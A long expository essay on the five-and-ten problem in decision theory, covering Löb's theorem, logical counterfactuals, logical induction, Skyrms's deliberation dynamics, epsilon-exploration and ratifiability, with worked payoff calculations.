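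Much of this is already in Velleman. The post adds a connection with Löb's theorem. An agent that believes "if I believe this sentence, it is true" must eventually believe the sentence. The author worries that there are many such sentences and some may contradict each other. The suggested solution is to make the agent a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them over time, so that it can choose its beliefs before it has settled on them. This doesn't help with provably self-fulfilling sentences, because if two of them conflict, the system is inconsistent however long the agent waits.

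The proposal works better for credences. Reaber imagines a mind reader who measures your credence c in some proposition and then sets the proposition's chance to f(c). If you know your credence and you know f, you are rational only if c = f(c), since otherwise you would hold one credence while being certain that the chance was different. In one of his cases, the king of Mars holds you captive. Each day he sends you a prisoner's case history and has the prisoner executed with a chance equal to your credence that the execution will happen, so every credence is a fixed point. Reaber suggests that after many days you might come to think of yourself as simply deciding the prisoner's fate.

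Now suppose the king hands you the ten with chance c and the five otherwise. You can expect

10c + 5(1 − c) = 5 + 5c

dollars, which is highest when c = 1. Reaber doubts that the rules for rational belief can select a fixed point. Considerations of accuracy favour the ones farthest from one half, but here these are 0 and 1, which are equally far. The post's rule selects 1, and you get the ten. It also avoids dividing by zero, because it compares what you would expect at c = 1 with what you would expect at c = 0, and neither figure is conditional on an act you have ruled out.

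To use the rule, though, you have to know what would happen if you believed something else. The king's captive knows this because he knows how the king sets the chance. A program has to work it out from its code, which determines both its beliefs and its acts. If it can prove that it won't come to believe that it will take the ten, then "if I believed it, I would get nothing" is true in the logician's sense, and the five-and-ten problem returns with beliefs in place of acts. The post's author has a related reservation about the proposal, because it needs an account of *logical counterfactuals*, statements of what would follow if a logically false sentence were true, such as "this program outputs 10" when it provably outputs 5.

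A commenter objected that a person is like two agents, one that wants to get things done and one that likes lying in bed, and that predicting you will stay in bed doesn't stop you from staying there. One reply was that a correct algorithm chooses the best act by definition, so predicting its behaviour would lead to the best act. This assumes that the algorithm is already correct, but the program in the five-and-ten problem predicts itself perfectly and still takes $5 instead of $10.

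Some agents have no fixed point. Under a chicken rule for credences, an agent takes the five if its credence in taking the five is exactly 0, and otherwise takes the ten because it pays more. If f(c) is the chance that the agent takes the five when its credence is c, then f(0) = 1 and f(c) = 0 for every c above 0, so no credence is correct. Reaber makes what he calls a passable case that people never face such dilemmas. Part of his case is that nobody can measure a human credence exactly, so f should have no jumps, and a function from credences to chances without jumps always has a fixed point. This argument doesn't apply to a program that stores its credence as a number, because the program can read that number exactly.

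## What changes when the act is a theorem about the agent's own code

The woman at the table may be unsure which bill she will take, much as she is unsure whether it will rain. Even if she becomes certain that she will take the ten, taking the five would not be a logical contradiction. But when a program is deterministic and its code and inputs are known, "this program returns 10" is a statement of arithmetic. If it is true, "this program returns 5" is as impossible as 1 + 1 = 3.

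### Coins and digits

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes a computer with one input wire and one output wire. You know which algorithm it runs, but not what it will output. If the input depends on a coin toss you didn't see, you have *empirical uncertainty*, and you need to look at the coin to resolve it. If the algorithm works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, you have *logical uncertainty*, which you could resolve by calculating the digit yourself.

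Ordinary probability theory has room only for the first. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the program does return 10. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the program returns 10", because logicians count an "if" sentence as true whenever its second half is true. So

P(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ P(the program returns 10)

The left side is 1, so the right side is also 1. This result depends on *logical omniscience*, the assumption that a reasoner is certain of every logical truth.

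The philosophers' ideal deliberator may also be logically omniscient, but she can't deduce her act from logic alone. To become certain that she will take the ten, she needs a premise about herself, such as that she will choose rationally, and Levi can advise her not to rely on it while she is choosing. An omniscient program needs only its code and its input. If it knows those, the rules of probability require it to assign an option-credence of 1 to one act and 0 to every other, so it can't obey both those rules and the weak thesis as Rabinowicz words it.

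### Less than certain and still wrong

Demski and Garrabrant warn that letting the agent be unsure of its act until it has worked the act out does not eliminate the problem, though the assumption seems natural because no real program is omniscient. The program that took the five is already an example. It could use only what it proved in a limited search, and a single spurious proof was enough to make it take the five.

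Uncertainty about the environment doesn't help much either. A program may know its code perfectly and still be uncertain whether its hardware will run it correctly. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that if the program is 95% certain that it faces the two bills as described, the same problem can arise within that 95%. Suppose the ten seems to be worth $0 there and $10 in the remaining 5%. The program then values the ten at 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 10 = $0.50, so it still prefers the five.

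Logical uncertainty can even introduce a new mistake. Suppose the five-dollar bill is worth $100 to a collector if a long calculation on its serial number comes out a certain way, and the program assigns that outcome a 1% probability. The program also predicts that it would take the five only after doing the calculation and getting the lucky result. Its credence that the bill is worth $100, given that it takes the five, is therefore close to 1. If it values acts by such conditional credences, it takes the five without doing the calculation. On average it gets 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5 = $5.95, when it could have had $10 by taking the ten.

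This program was never certain of its act, and it went wrong because it treated the act as evidence about arithmetic. It would probably notice the mistake after taking a few fives and seeing what they are worth. The opposite mistake, as in the cosmic-ray example, is harder to notice because a program that avoids an act learns nothing about it.

### The wrong "if"

A much simpler diagnosis of the five-and-ten problem is that the program uses the wrong "if". It interprets "if" as the *material conditional* of logic, which nobody would use to choose between two bills. On this view, the problem is a bug in one odd design, and almost any other design would avoid it.

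Philosophers had a better "if" available. In 1978 Gibbard and Harper valued acts by subjunctive conditionals such as "if she took the five, she would get five dollars". Write A □→ o for "if the agent did A, o would result", and V(o) for the value of o. Their formula is then

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ o) × V(o)

The woman can be certain that she will take the ten and also certain that she would get five dollars if she took the five. So U(five) = 1 × 5 = 5 and U(ten) = 1 × 10 = 10. The formula doesn't divide by her credence in the act, so it never produces 0/0.

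Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis gave the standard account of what makes such conditionals true. We look at the possible worlds where the first half holds, pick the ones most like our own, and check whether the second half holds there. In the world most like ours where the woman takes the five, her hand moves a few inches to one side and she ends up with five dollars.

Demski and Garrabrant reply that this isn't enough for their examples, which need logical counterfactuals, or *counterlogicals*. If a program returns 10, there is no possible world where the same program returns 5 on the same input. The standard account makes every conditional with an impossible first half true, so in these cases the subjunctive "if" behaves just like the material one.

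Gibbard and Harper's formula gives absurd results in this case. Let the possible payoffs be 0, 5 and 10, and take a program that returns 10 and is certain of every logical truth. It is certain that it would get 0 if it took the five, that it would get 5, and that it would get 10. So

U(five) = 1 × 0 + 1 × 5 + 1 × 10 = 15

U(ten) = 1 × 10 = 10

The formula ranks the five highest. But if the program returned 5, the ten would be the impossible act, and the formula would value the ten at 15 and the five at 5. So no omniscient program can return the act that this formula ranks highest.

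The objector can answer that a computer is a physical object, so there is a possible world where a stray current makes the machine take the five, and in that world it has five dollars. If "takes the five" describes the machine and not the program, the act is possible and Gibbard and Harper's formula works. The objection therefore seems largely right in the case of the two bills.

It is weaker when something else depends on the same code. A stray current has the same drawback as Benson-Tilsen's one-line stand-in. It changes this machine's output but not the output of a copy in the next room, because the link between the copies is mathematical rather than physical.

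One respondent to the LessWrong question *how counterfactual are logical counterfactuals* argues that the Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't require logical counterfactuals, because two agents can make different choices in the same situation without contradiction. That is true of two people, and of two machines, since either might break, but not of one deterministic program that runs twice on the same input.

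### Worlds where arithmetic fails

Many philosophers reject the idea that a conditional with an impossible first half is automatically true. Daniel Nolan gave a well-known example in 1997. Nobody can square the circle with ruler and compass, but if Hobbes had secretly done it, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared. The conditional that says they would have cared seems plainly false, even though its first half is impossible.

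Garrabrant and colleagues give an example from mathematics. Asked in 1993 what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, a mathematician would have said that certain unusual elliptic curves exist. The theorem was proved a year later, so we can now derive 1 = 2 from its falsity by the ordinary rules of logic, but the 1993 answer still seems better.

A common remedy is to add *impossible worlds* to the possible ones and judge a conditional by the nearest worlds where its antecedent is true. Jaakko Hintikka used impossible worlds in the 1970s to describe people who don't see everything that follows from their beliefs. His impossible worlds look possible to someone who hasn't reasoned far enough.

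For the program that returns 10, we would need the nearest impossible world where it returns 5. There are several candidates:

- The program returns 5, the universe pays 5, and as much of arithmetic as possible stays the same.
- The program returns 5 because the ten really does pay 0 there, and the program proved it.
- The program returns 5, but 5 equals 10, so the universe pays 10.

Presumably everyone would choose the first. But the program needs a rule it can compute to select it, and "most like our world" isn't one.

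When there is a copy, it is less obvious whether the copy also returns 5 in the nearest impossible world. We have to give up either the true statement that the copy returns 10, if it does, or the principle that the same program returns the same output on the same input, if it doesn't. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, ask which laws of logic a logically impossible supposition violates and how the violation affects other statements, but they doubt whether these questions are meaningful.

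One might instead use a *paraconsistent* logic, in which not everything follows from a contradiction. The program could no longer derive every payoff from an act it has ruled out, but somebody would still have to decide what does follow from that act.

### Earlier doubts about omniscience and self-prediction

Philosophers and statisticians had complained about logical omniscience for decades. Garrabrant and colleagues trace the complaint back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. In 1967 Savage remarked that to comply with his own theory, someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to calculate the digit first, even if the calculation cost more than the prize.

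Ian Hacking proposed a remedy in the same year. Roughly, a person has to respect an implication only once she knows about it. A program that followed Hacking could have a credence of 0.3 that it will return 5 until it derived its act. That is a genuine option-credence, held while the program is still working out what to do. But as Garrabrant and colleagues observe, relaxing the rule in this way leaves open what a reasoner's credences should be before it finds the proof.

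In 1983, Daniel Garber approached omniscience through a puzzle about scientific evidence. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years when Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it, and the explanation counted strongly in the theory's favour. But a reasoner who was already certain of the oddity and saw at once everything a theory implies could not have gained any confidence in the theory from this explanation. Garber therefore treated "the theory implies the oddity" as a simple sentence with its own probability, which a scientist could be unsure of and later learn. He still required certainty about more elementary logical truths. The same treatment would work for "this code implies that the program returns 10".

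In 1950, Karl Popper argued that a calculating machine could not completely predict its own future states, even in a world governed by classical physics. One of his reasons was that a full description of the machine would have to include the description it was still writing, so the description would always be out of date.

This means a program can't predict its act by simulating itself in full before acting. The five-and-ten problem can still arise, because the program only has to prove which bill it takes, and Löb's theorem lets it do that without running its own code.

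So each ingredient of the safety researchers' problem was available well before 2010, but their combination raises a difficulty that Hacking and Garber did not have to deal with. The program is uncertain about a mathematical sentence that describes its own output, and its output depends on what it concludes. When it concludes that taking the ten yields nothing, it returns 5, which it might not have done after a different search. By contrast, a reasoner's conclusion can't change a digit of π or what Einstein's theory implies.

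### A market in mathematical sentences

*Logical Induction* provides a standard for the credences a reasoner holds before the proof, which Hacking's proposal lacked. It starts from the *Dutch book*, a set of bets that is certain to lose money for whoever accepts it. The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them is open to a Dutch book. But a bookmaker who knows a theorem can make one against anybody who doesn't know it, so only an omniscient reasoner is safe. Hacking, and later Ellery Eells, called for a weaker requirement. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that a reasoner be safe from bookmakers with limited computing time.

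Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell that share, so if its price for "the program returns 10" is 70 cents today, its probability is 0.7. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly outputs the sentences it has proved.

The traders are programs too. Each day a trader must choose its trades in *polynomial time*, meaning the time this takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A gain or loss is possible if it is compatible with what the prover has published so far. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader exploits, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such sequences exist.

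This would produce sensible credences because traders can exploit inconsistent prices. Suppose "the program returns 5" is priced at 50 cents and "the program returns 10" at 70 cents, when exactly one of the two must be true. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.20 and later pay out $1, gaining 20 cents without knowing what the program does. If the market kept making mistakes of this size about similar programs, the trader's gains would have no limit. So in a logical inductor the two prices must eventually add up to roughly $1, often long before anybody could run the programs.

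Other good properties follow from the same argument. If a price kept swinging forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so every price settles. If no quick method predicts the distant digits of π, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

A logical inductor also assigns prices to sentences about its own prices, such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If a trader could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change gradually as prices change, which guarantees that a stable price exists. Reaber's argument about human fixed points also ruled out sudden jumps, but here the prices are exact numbers and the restriction is on the traders.

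All these guarantees concern the long run. One theorem in the paper implies that a logical inductor would remain one if every price on the 23rd day were set to 0. The guarantees therefore don't protect an agent that makes its only choice on that day. The algorithm is also far too slow to use and is intended as a theoretical ideal.

### Conditional prices for an act the agent rejects

If an agent faces the two bills every day, uses a logical inductor for its beliefs, and always takes the ten, then each sentence "the agent takes the ten on day *n*" is a theorem. A logical inductor learns patterns of this kind, so the probability it assigns to these sentences approaches 1, and the probability it assigns to taking the five approaches 0.

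Suppose one day the inductor assigns probability 0.002 to "the agent takes the five" and 0.0015 to "the agent takes the five and gets nothing." Both sentences are false, so both probabilities are within 0.002 of the correct value, 0. But the conditional probability that the agent gets nothing, given that it takes the five, is 0.0015 / 0.002 = 0.75. The inductor is therefore badly wrong about what *would* happen if the agent took the five, even though its beliefs about what does happen are very accurate.

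Traders have little reason to correct this. A bet on what the five pays is void unless the agent takes the five, and it never does. The error is harmless here, but an agent that always took the five could make the same sort of error about the ten, and then a spurious counterfactual would persist without any spurious proof. The usual suggestion is to have the agent explore occasionally, which has its own difficulties.

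If the price of an act is exactly 0, the ratio is undefined, and Garrabrant and colleagues set the conditional probability to 1 for every outcome. They call this nonstandard but convenient, and suggest that a reader may ignore such cases or justify the choice by the principle that anything follows from a contradiction. For an agent that has ruled out taking the five, the conditional probabilities of getting 0, 5 and 10 dollars are all 1, so taking the five again appears to be worth 0 + 5 + 10 = 15 dollars, as it did on the standard account of subjunctives. An agent comparing its options can't ignore these cases the way a mathematician can.

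A logical inductor's prices conditional on a sentence form a logical inductor for the original axioms plus that sentence, but this theorem guarantees nothing about acts the agent rejects. Suppose the program returns 10, and we add "the program returns 5" as an axiom to see what would happen if it did. The enlarged set of axioms is inconsistent. Once the prover outputs the contradiction, no assignment of true and false to the sentences is consistent with its output. No trader then has any possible gains to count, so any prices meet the criterion.

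Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) come close to stating this limitation in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the same work. If the axioms never settle a sentence, its price stays away from both 0 and 1 even in the limit. They note that such beliefs are easy to condition on, and that conditioning on extreme beliefs can cause problems. This result doesn't cover a deterministic program's act, because the axioms settle what the program does.

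Until the prover establishes Fermat's last theorem, the prices have to allow that it could be false, and if the proof takes a long time, the conditional prices may well be sensible. An agent that is still choosing seems to be in this position, provided that neither the prover nor the traders have anticipated its choice. But Garrabrant and colleagues have no theorem showing that the conditional prices would be sensible, and they list questions about impossible suppositions among the problems that logical induction leaves open.

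### Proposals for logical counterfactuals

One proposal is to stop deriving counterfactuals from what the agent can prove. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) calls a theory *inferential* if it computes counterfactuals from ordinary conditionals, and *subjective* if it does not require this. The paper applies the distinction to the Troll Bridge puzzle.

In one version of the puzzle, an agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying where it is. A troll will blow up the bridge, at a cost of 10 to the agent, if the agent crosses and its logic is inconsistent. With an inferential theory, the agent reasons as follows:

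1. Suppose my logic proves "if I cross, the bridge blows up".
2. I would then value crossing at −10 and stay where I am.
3. If I crossed anyway, my logic would have to be inconsistent, and the troll would blow up the bridge.
4. So if there is a proof of "if I cross, the bridge blows up", that sentence is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of it.

The agent never crosses, although its logic is consistent and the bridge is safe. An agent with a subjective theory of counterfactuals can accept the proof and still believe that it would reach the other side if it crossed, which seems right. But if counterfactuals don't have to agree with the agent's proofs, something else has to keep them from being absurd, and the subjective theory alone doesn't specify what. Demski and Garrabrant make a related complaint that calling counterfactuals subjective doesn't explain what intelligent agents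 are doing when they make decisions.

Linear logic describes the options differently, by treating a statement as a resource that can be used up. If a vending machine sells chocolate bars and gum for a dollar each, a customer with one dollar can make either exchange but not both. Likewise, "the opportunity gives $5" and "the opportunity gives $10" can both be correct descriptions of the options, though the agent can use the opportunity only once. The terms of an exchange stay the same even if nobody makes it, so taking the five dollars can't reduce what the ten-dollar exchange pays to nothing.

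This model works well for the example of the two bills and doesn't require the agent to know its own code. But if the model leaves out the code, it also leaves out any dependence between the agent and its copies. Including the code requires explaining how several exchanges can be available to an agent whose program can make only one of them.

Other proposals try to avoid logical counterfactuals. In one, the agent supposes that its code is different instead of supposing that arithmetic is. "If I took the five, I would be a program that takes fives" supposes nothing impossible, because many such programs exist, and each of them gets $5. The agent must then be uncertain which program it is, or at least reason as if it were. It also has to decide which of those programs it would be, and some of them take the five because they are badly broken, much like the agent struck by a cosmic ray.

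Demski and Garrabrant consider the possibility that there are no correct counterfactuals. From outside, we can easily say how much the agent would have received by taking either bill, because writing down the problem already divides the world into an agent and a universe with a gap where the agent goes. We can put a different program in the gap and see what happens. The agent can't observe that division from inside, and Demski and Garrabrant suggest that our confidence about the right answer may come from the way we set up the problem. They still think there is something to explain, since people manage to take the $10 bill.

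The discussion was still open in 2026. LessWrong's wiki entry *5-and-10*, last edited in March of that year, presents the problem as how to construct a theory of logical counterfactuals. Giving the right answer about the two bills is probably too easy a test for proposals, because so many methods pass it, including Gibbard and Harper's when "takes the five" describes a machine. Cases where a copy of the agent is also choosing are a harder test.

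## Probabilities that change while the agent decides

Levi and Spohn don't let the woman at the table use a credence that she will take the ten while she is still choosing. Skyrms gives her one and lets it change. In his 1990 book *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*, an agent starts with a credence in each of her options, works out how good each one looks, shifts her credences towards the better ones, and repeats the process.

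### Moving towards the better acts

Pacuit (2012), in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, sets out the model in a series of lecture slides. The agent's *state of indecision* is a list of credences, one for each option, that add up to 1. The value of the *status quo* is the average of the options' expected utilities, weighted by those credences. If she thinks she is equally likely to take either bill, the status quo is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.5. An option's *covetability* is the amount by which it beats the status quo, or 0 if it doesn't:

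cov(A) = max(EU(A) − status quo, 0)

Her new credence in A is then

P′(A) = (k × P(A) + cov(A)) / (k + the sum of all covetabilities)

The constant k is the *index of caution*, and the higher it is, the more slowly she moves. The rule is called the Nash rule because, according to *Dynamic Deliberation* (Harper 1993), it comes from a construction that John Nash used to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium.

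The agent doesn't need to move in small steps when she is choosing between two bills on a table. Once she has calculated that the ten is better, she should just take it, and Skyrms calls deliberation in such cases trivial. But sometimes an agent who leans towards an act thereby learns something that changes what her acts are worth. If she thinks this might lead her to a different decision, and she loses nothing by thinking longer, she should go on deliberating. She can stop at a *deliberational equilibrium*, a state that another round of deliberation would leave unchanged.

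### Death in Damascus

The standard example is a story Gibbard and Harper told in 1978. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death, who predicts very well, has already chosen a city by predicting where the man will be. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* points out that Skyrms used a puzzle of the same form, the Mean Demon, in an early discussion of his model in 1982.

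Let survival be worth 10 and death 0, and suppose the man is certain that Death has predicted correctly. His credence that Death is in Aleppo then always equals his credence that he will go there himself. If both start at 0.8,

EU(Aleppo) = 0.2 × 10 = 2

EU(Damascus) = 0.8 × 10 = 8

status quo = 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2

Damascus has a covetability of 8 − 3.2 = 4.8, and Aleppo has none. With k = 10, his credence in staying rises from 0.2 to

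(10 × 0.2 + 4.8) / (10 + 4.8) = 0.46

and his credence in going to Aleppo falls to 0.54. Now that he expects to stay, Damascus looks more dangerous than it did. His credence in Aleppo falls to 0.52 in the next round and 0.51 in the one after, and it approaches 0.50. At 0.50 each city is worth 5, the status quo is also worth 5, and he has no reason to move. Rabinowicz had this sort of feedback in mind when he argued that option-credences can help explain unstable decisions.

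A less cautious man may never settle. With k = 1, his credence in Aleppo drops from 0.8 to 0.14, jumps back to 0.88, and eventually alternates between about 0.89 and 0.11 forever. The online simulator *Deliberation Dynamics* (2008), by wo, includes Death in Damascus among its examples and suggests a higher k to users who can't reach an equilibrium.

The cautious man still has to go to one of the cities. Wolfgang Schwarz considers two ways of understanding the man's final state. It might be a special state of mind that some chancy process resolves, or it might just be a pair of equal credences about what he will do. Schwarz reports that Frank Arntzenius adopted the second view and that Arif Ahmed calls it "deliberational decision theory". On that view, the model specifies what the man should believe about his choice but not which city he should choose. Schwarz isn't sure what the man should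 do.

### The same rule with two payoff tables

The two bills involve no such feedback, but we can still apply the Nash rule to them. The agent starts at 50/50 with k = 10. In one case she knows the true payoffs. In the other she believes the conclusion of the program's spurious proof, that the five pays 5 and the ten pays 0.

| Round | True payoffs: credence in taking the ten | Status quo | Spurious payoffs: credence in taking the five | Status quo |
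|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 7.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 8.00 | 0.60 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 8.33 | 0.67 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 8.57 | 0.71 | 3.57 |

The credences are identical because one bill beats the other by $5 in both cases. An agent with the spurious payoffs moves towards the five as fast as a well-informed agent moves towards the ten. A more cautious agent takes longer to reach the same bill. The Nash rule takes the payoffs as given, but in the five-and-ten problem the agent's payoffs are wrong.

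Skyrms also studied a second rule, the Darwin rule, which multiplies each credence by the option's expected utility and divides the product by the status quo. With the true payoffs, her credence in taking the ten goes from 0.5 to 0.5 × 10 / 7.5 = 0.67 in one round. With the spurious payoffs, her credence in taking the five goes to 0.5 × 5 / 2.5 = 1. She is then stuck even if someone corrects the payoffs, because her credence in taking the ten is 0 and multiplying it leaves it at 0. Under the Nash rule she could recover, since the corrected payoffs would raise that credence from 0 to 5/15, or one third.

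Pacuit quotes a remark in which Skyrms counts this kind of recovery against the Nash rule. Skyrms thought one could argue that an agent who is absolutely sure she won't perform an act should leave it out of her deliberation. This is close to Levi's view of what an option is. But leaving the act out is poor advice for an agent whose certainty came from a spurious proof, because it stops her from reconsidering.

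A puzzle in Skyrms (1990), *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, comes closer to the five-and-ten problem, because what the agent expects to do really does affect what she expects to get. He calls it the Nice Demon. Here it is with his payoffs multiplied by five. A demon predicts which of two boxes the woman will open. If it predicts the first, it puts $5 there and leaves the second empty. If it predicts the second, it puts $10 there and leaves the first empty. She is certain that it predicts correctly, and she starts out 90% confident that she will open the first box. So

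EU(first) = 0.9 × 5 = 4.5

EU(second) = 0.1 × 10 = 1

Under the Nash rule she becomes more and more confident that she will open the first box, and she ends up with $5. If she had started less than two-thirds confident of this, she would have ended up with $10. Like the program, she gets the smaller amount because of what she believed about her own act, although her initial credence was moderate. But the second box is empty when she opens the first, whereas the ten-dollar bill is on the table whatever the program does.

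### An act that would mean something had broken

Both agents in the table satisfy the weak thesis, since their credences are strictly between 0 and 1 in every round. The agent in Demski and Garrabrant's cosmic-ray case satisfies it too. That agent always goes left because it would go right only if its circuits were damaged. Suppose the left-hand path is worth 5 and the right-hand path 10, the chance of damage is one in a million, and a damaged agent loses 1000 whichever way it goes.

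If the agent uses conditional credences, going right is worth −1000. If it instead treats the damage as something its choice of path doesn't affect, then

EU(right) = 0.999999 × 10 + 0.000001 × (−1000) = 9.999

The agent's credence in going right may be accurate, but the agent wrongly assumes that going right on purpose would be like going right by accident. Demski and Garrabrant add that this reasoning has gone wrong if it is why the agent always goes left.

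Causal decision theorists would therefore say they can answer this case, and they seem to be right. Their answer requires the agent to already know that paths don't damage circuits. A designer could tell it this, but Demski and Garrabrant want to know how an embedded agent could form reasonable expectations of this kind by itself.

### Exploring on purpose

One way is *epsilon-exploration*, in which an agent takes each available act with some small probability, ε (epsilon), and observes the result. If it faces enough similar choices, it will eventually take the ten and learn that it pays 10.

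The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it could prove that it wasn't about to explore, it could prove that it wouldn't take the ten, and the spurious proof would be available again. Predictable exploration could also limit what the agent learns, because an agent that can tell exploring days from ordinary days can treat them as different situations. It might learn that the ten pays 10 on exploring days and learn nothing about its value on other days.

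A reader called Gurkenglas suggested a cheaper remedy in the comments on *Decision Theory* by abramdemski and Garrabrant (2018), an online version of the same material. The agent takes the bill it prefers with probability 1 − ε and the other one with probability ε. Suppose it finds a proof that the ten pays nothing. It then expects (1 − ε) × 5 = 5 − 5ε, but what it gets on average is

(1 − ε) × 5 + ε × 10 = 5 + 5ε

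So acting on the proof no longer makes its conclusion true, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

Garrabrant replied that this is a grain of exploration, not just of uncertainty, because the agent does take the ten now and then. He thought uncertainty alone would make things worse, since nothing would justify it. He also pointed out that an agent without a reset button will sometimes explore something irreversible, such as shutting itself off.

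Gurkenglas then explained that his ε was infinitely small, so the unlikely act never happens and serves only to prevent division by zero. Garrabrant answered with a case in which twins, two agents with the same code, each choose a bill and both get nothing if they choose differently. Let p be the probability that one of them takes the ten. It can prove that the twins choose alike, so its payoff is 5(1 − p) + 10p = 5 + 5p. But if it can also prove by Löb's theorem that its twin takes the five, its payoff is 5(1 − p) + 0 = 5 − 5p. Garrabrant assumes that an agent with two conflicting proofs takes the five by default. Both twins then take the five, which makes the second proof self-fulfilling.

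Gurkenglas denied that the agent could prove the twins choose alike, because each has its own tiny chance of doing something else. His objection seems fair if the two chances are independent. But then he relies on a source of randomness that the rest of the world doesn't share, and Garrabrant argued against such a source because it restores the boundary between agent and environment that an embedded agent lacks.

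### What a random theft teaches

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from exploring. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, you are an epsilon-explorer applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read your source code, and wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it.

If you steal at random, it may go well for you, because the interviewer might not predict it or might see no point in punishing a one-off anomaly. You would learn that stealing pays. But if you then stole whenever it seemed profitable, the interviewer would see this in your code and hire someone else. Your data would be accurate for unpredictable thefts, but not for the policy of stealing that you are considering.

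### A market that never tests its bets

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) formalizes both difficulties. Its agent chooses between the five and the ten every day and gets its beliefs from a logical inductor, the market in mathematical sentences from the 2016 paper. The agent calculates its expected payoff conditional on taking each bill, then takes the bill with the higher expected payoff.

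Garrabrant describes a logical inductor that makes such an agent take the five every day, though one would hope that it eventually learns to take the ten. One trader starts with most of the money in the market. Every day it bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the five and nothing if it takes the ten. The first bet is accurate, and the second is void because the agent never takes the ten. The trader therefore loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day, and no other trader has enough money to move the prices.

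A commenter, William_S, asked whether the market could be made to give every act a probability of at least ε before each decision. Sam Eisenstat replied that this wouldn't cost the trader anything, because the trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the ten, not if the market merely gives that act some probability. The weak thesis requires even less than William_S proposed, since any probability above 0 satisfies it. So an agent can keep a sizable credence in taking the ten and still take the five every time.

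Eisenstat also conceded that this case has an easier solution. If the inductor gives probability 1 to whatever has been proved and keeps its beliefs logically consistent, the agent will take the ten. The choice between the two bills stands in for harder ones, where the agent can't prove what its actions will yield and has to generalize from experience.

Garrabrant then adds exploration. If the agent's credence in taking either bill falls below ε, it takes that bill, and otherwise it compares the payoffs as before. This works, and in the long run it takes the ten on all but a fraction ε of the days. He then changes the payoffs so that the agent gets its bill plus $100 multiplied by the credence it had in taking the five (he divides everything by 1000, which changes nothing here). With ε at 0.01, the approximate payoffs are:

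| | On an ordinary day | On a day when it explores |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that nearly always takes the five | 5 + 99 = 104 | 10 + 99 = 109 |
| An agent that nearly always takes the ten | 10 + 1 = 11 | 5 + 1 = 6 |

When the agent explores, its credence stays the same and only the bill it takes changes, so it always finds that the ten pays $5 more. It learns to take the ten and gets about $11 a day when it could have had $104.

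An agent following the Nash rule would do the same. The ten is $5 better whatever her credence in taking the five, so her credence in taking the ten rises from 0.50 to 0.60 and then 0.67, as before. Meanwhile the value of the status quo falls from $57.50 to $48 to $41.67, so each step towards the better act leaves her worse off.

Garrabrant thinks this is a mistake, and observes that the case is basically Newcomb's problem with a predictor that knows exactly as much as the agent does. Causal decision theorists recommend taking the extra money in Newcomb's problem and would probably recommend the ten here too. But they can't say here that somebody else made the prediction long ago, because the credence is the agent's own. Choosing the best fixed point, as proposed in the forum post on decisions and predictions, would mean taking the five, because an agent certain of taking the five gets 105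 while one certain of taking the ten gets 10.

The same thing happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that tries to predict the agent and copy it. With the payoffs from Critch's example, two cooperators get 2 each. When the agent defects at random, the opponent fails to predict this and cooperates, so the agent gets 3. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to expect this and defects too, and they both end up with 1.

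Garrabrant's second obstacle is about what the agent knows about the world. Each day the agent learns a random bit, 0 or 1, that a powerful predictor doesn't know. When the bit is 0, the agent gets only the bill it takes. When the bit is 1, it also gets up to $100, depending on how confident the predictor is that it would have taken the five if the bit had been 0. The best policy is to take the five on 0 and the ten on 1, for an average of about (5 + 110) / 2 = $57.50. But on 0 the agent gets more by taking the ten, and on 1 it is too late to affect what it would have done on 0. It therefore learns to take the ten almost every time and averages about $10.

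Garrabrant compares this to poker, where a player may play a weak hand in a way that lets her hide a strong one on another occasion. Updateless decision theory handles such cases by choosing a policy using the beliefs the agent had before it learned the bit. Nobody knew how to do this with a logical inductor, which, unlike a Bayesian, has no original set of beliefs to go back to. Being less certain of its own action wouldn't help the agent, because its trouble comes from having learned the bit.

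### Ratifiability

Philosophers had met several of these difficulties by 1990. In 1983 Jeffrey proposed that an agent should choose a *ratifiable* act, one that still looks best on the assumption that she has chosen it. Ellery Eells had discussed related ideas the year before. In Skyrms's version, A is ratifiable if

U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every option B

where U(B | A) is what she would expect from B given the beliefs she would have if she learned that she was going to do A.

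This rules out the agent's choice in the cosmic-ray case. If the agent goes left, its circuits must be fine, so the right-hand path would bring 10 instead of 5, and going left isn't ratifiable. In Death in Damascus, neither city is ratifiable. In the Nice Demon case, both boxes are ratifiable, including the one with only $5.

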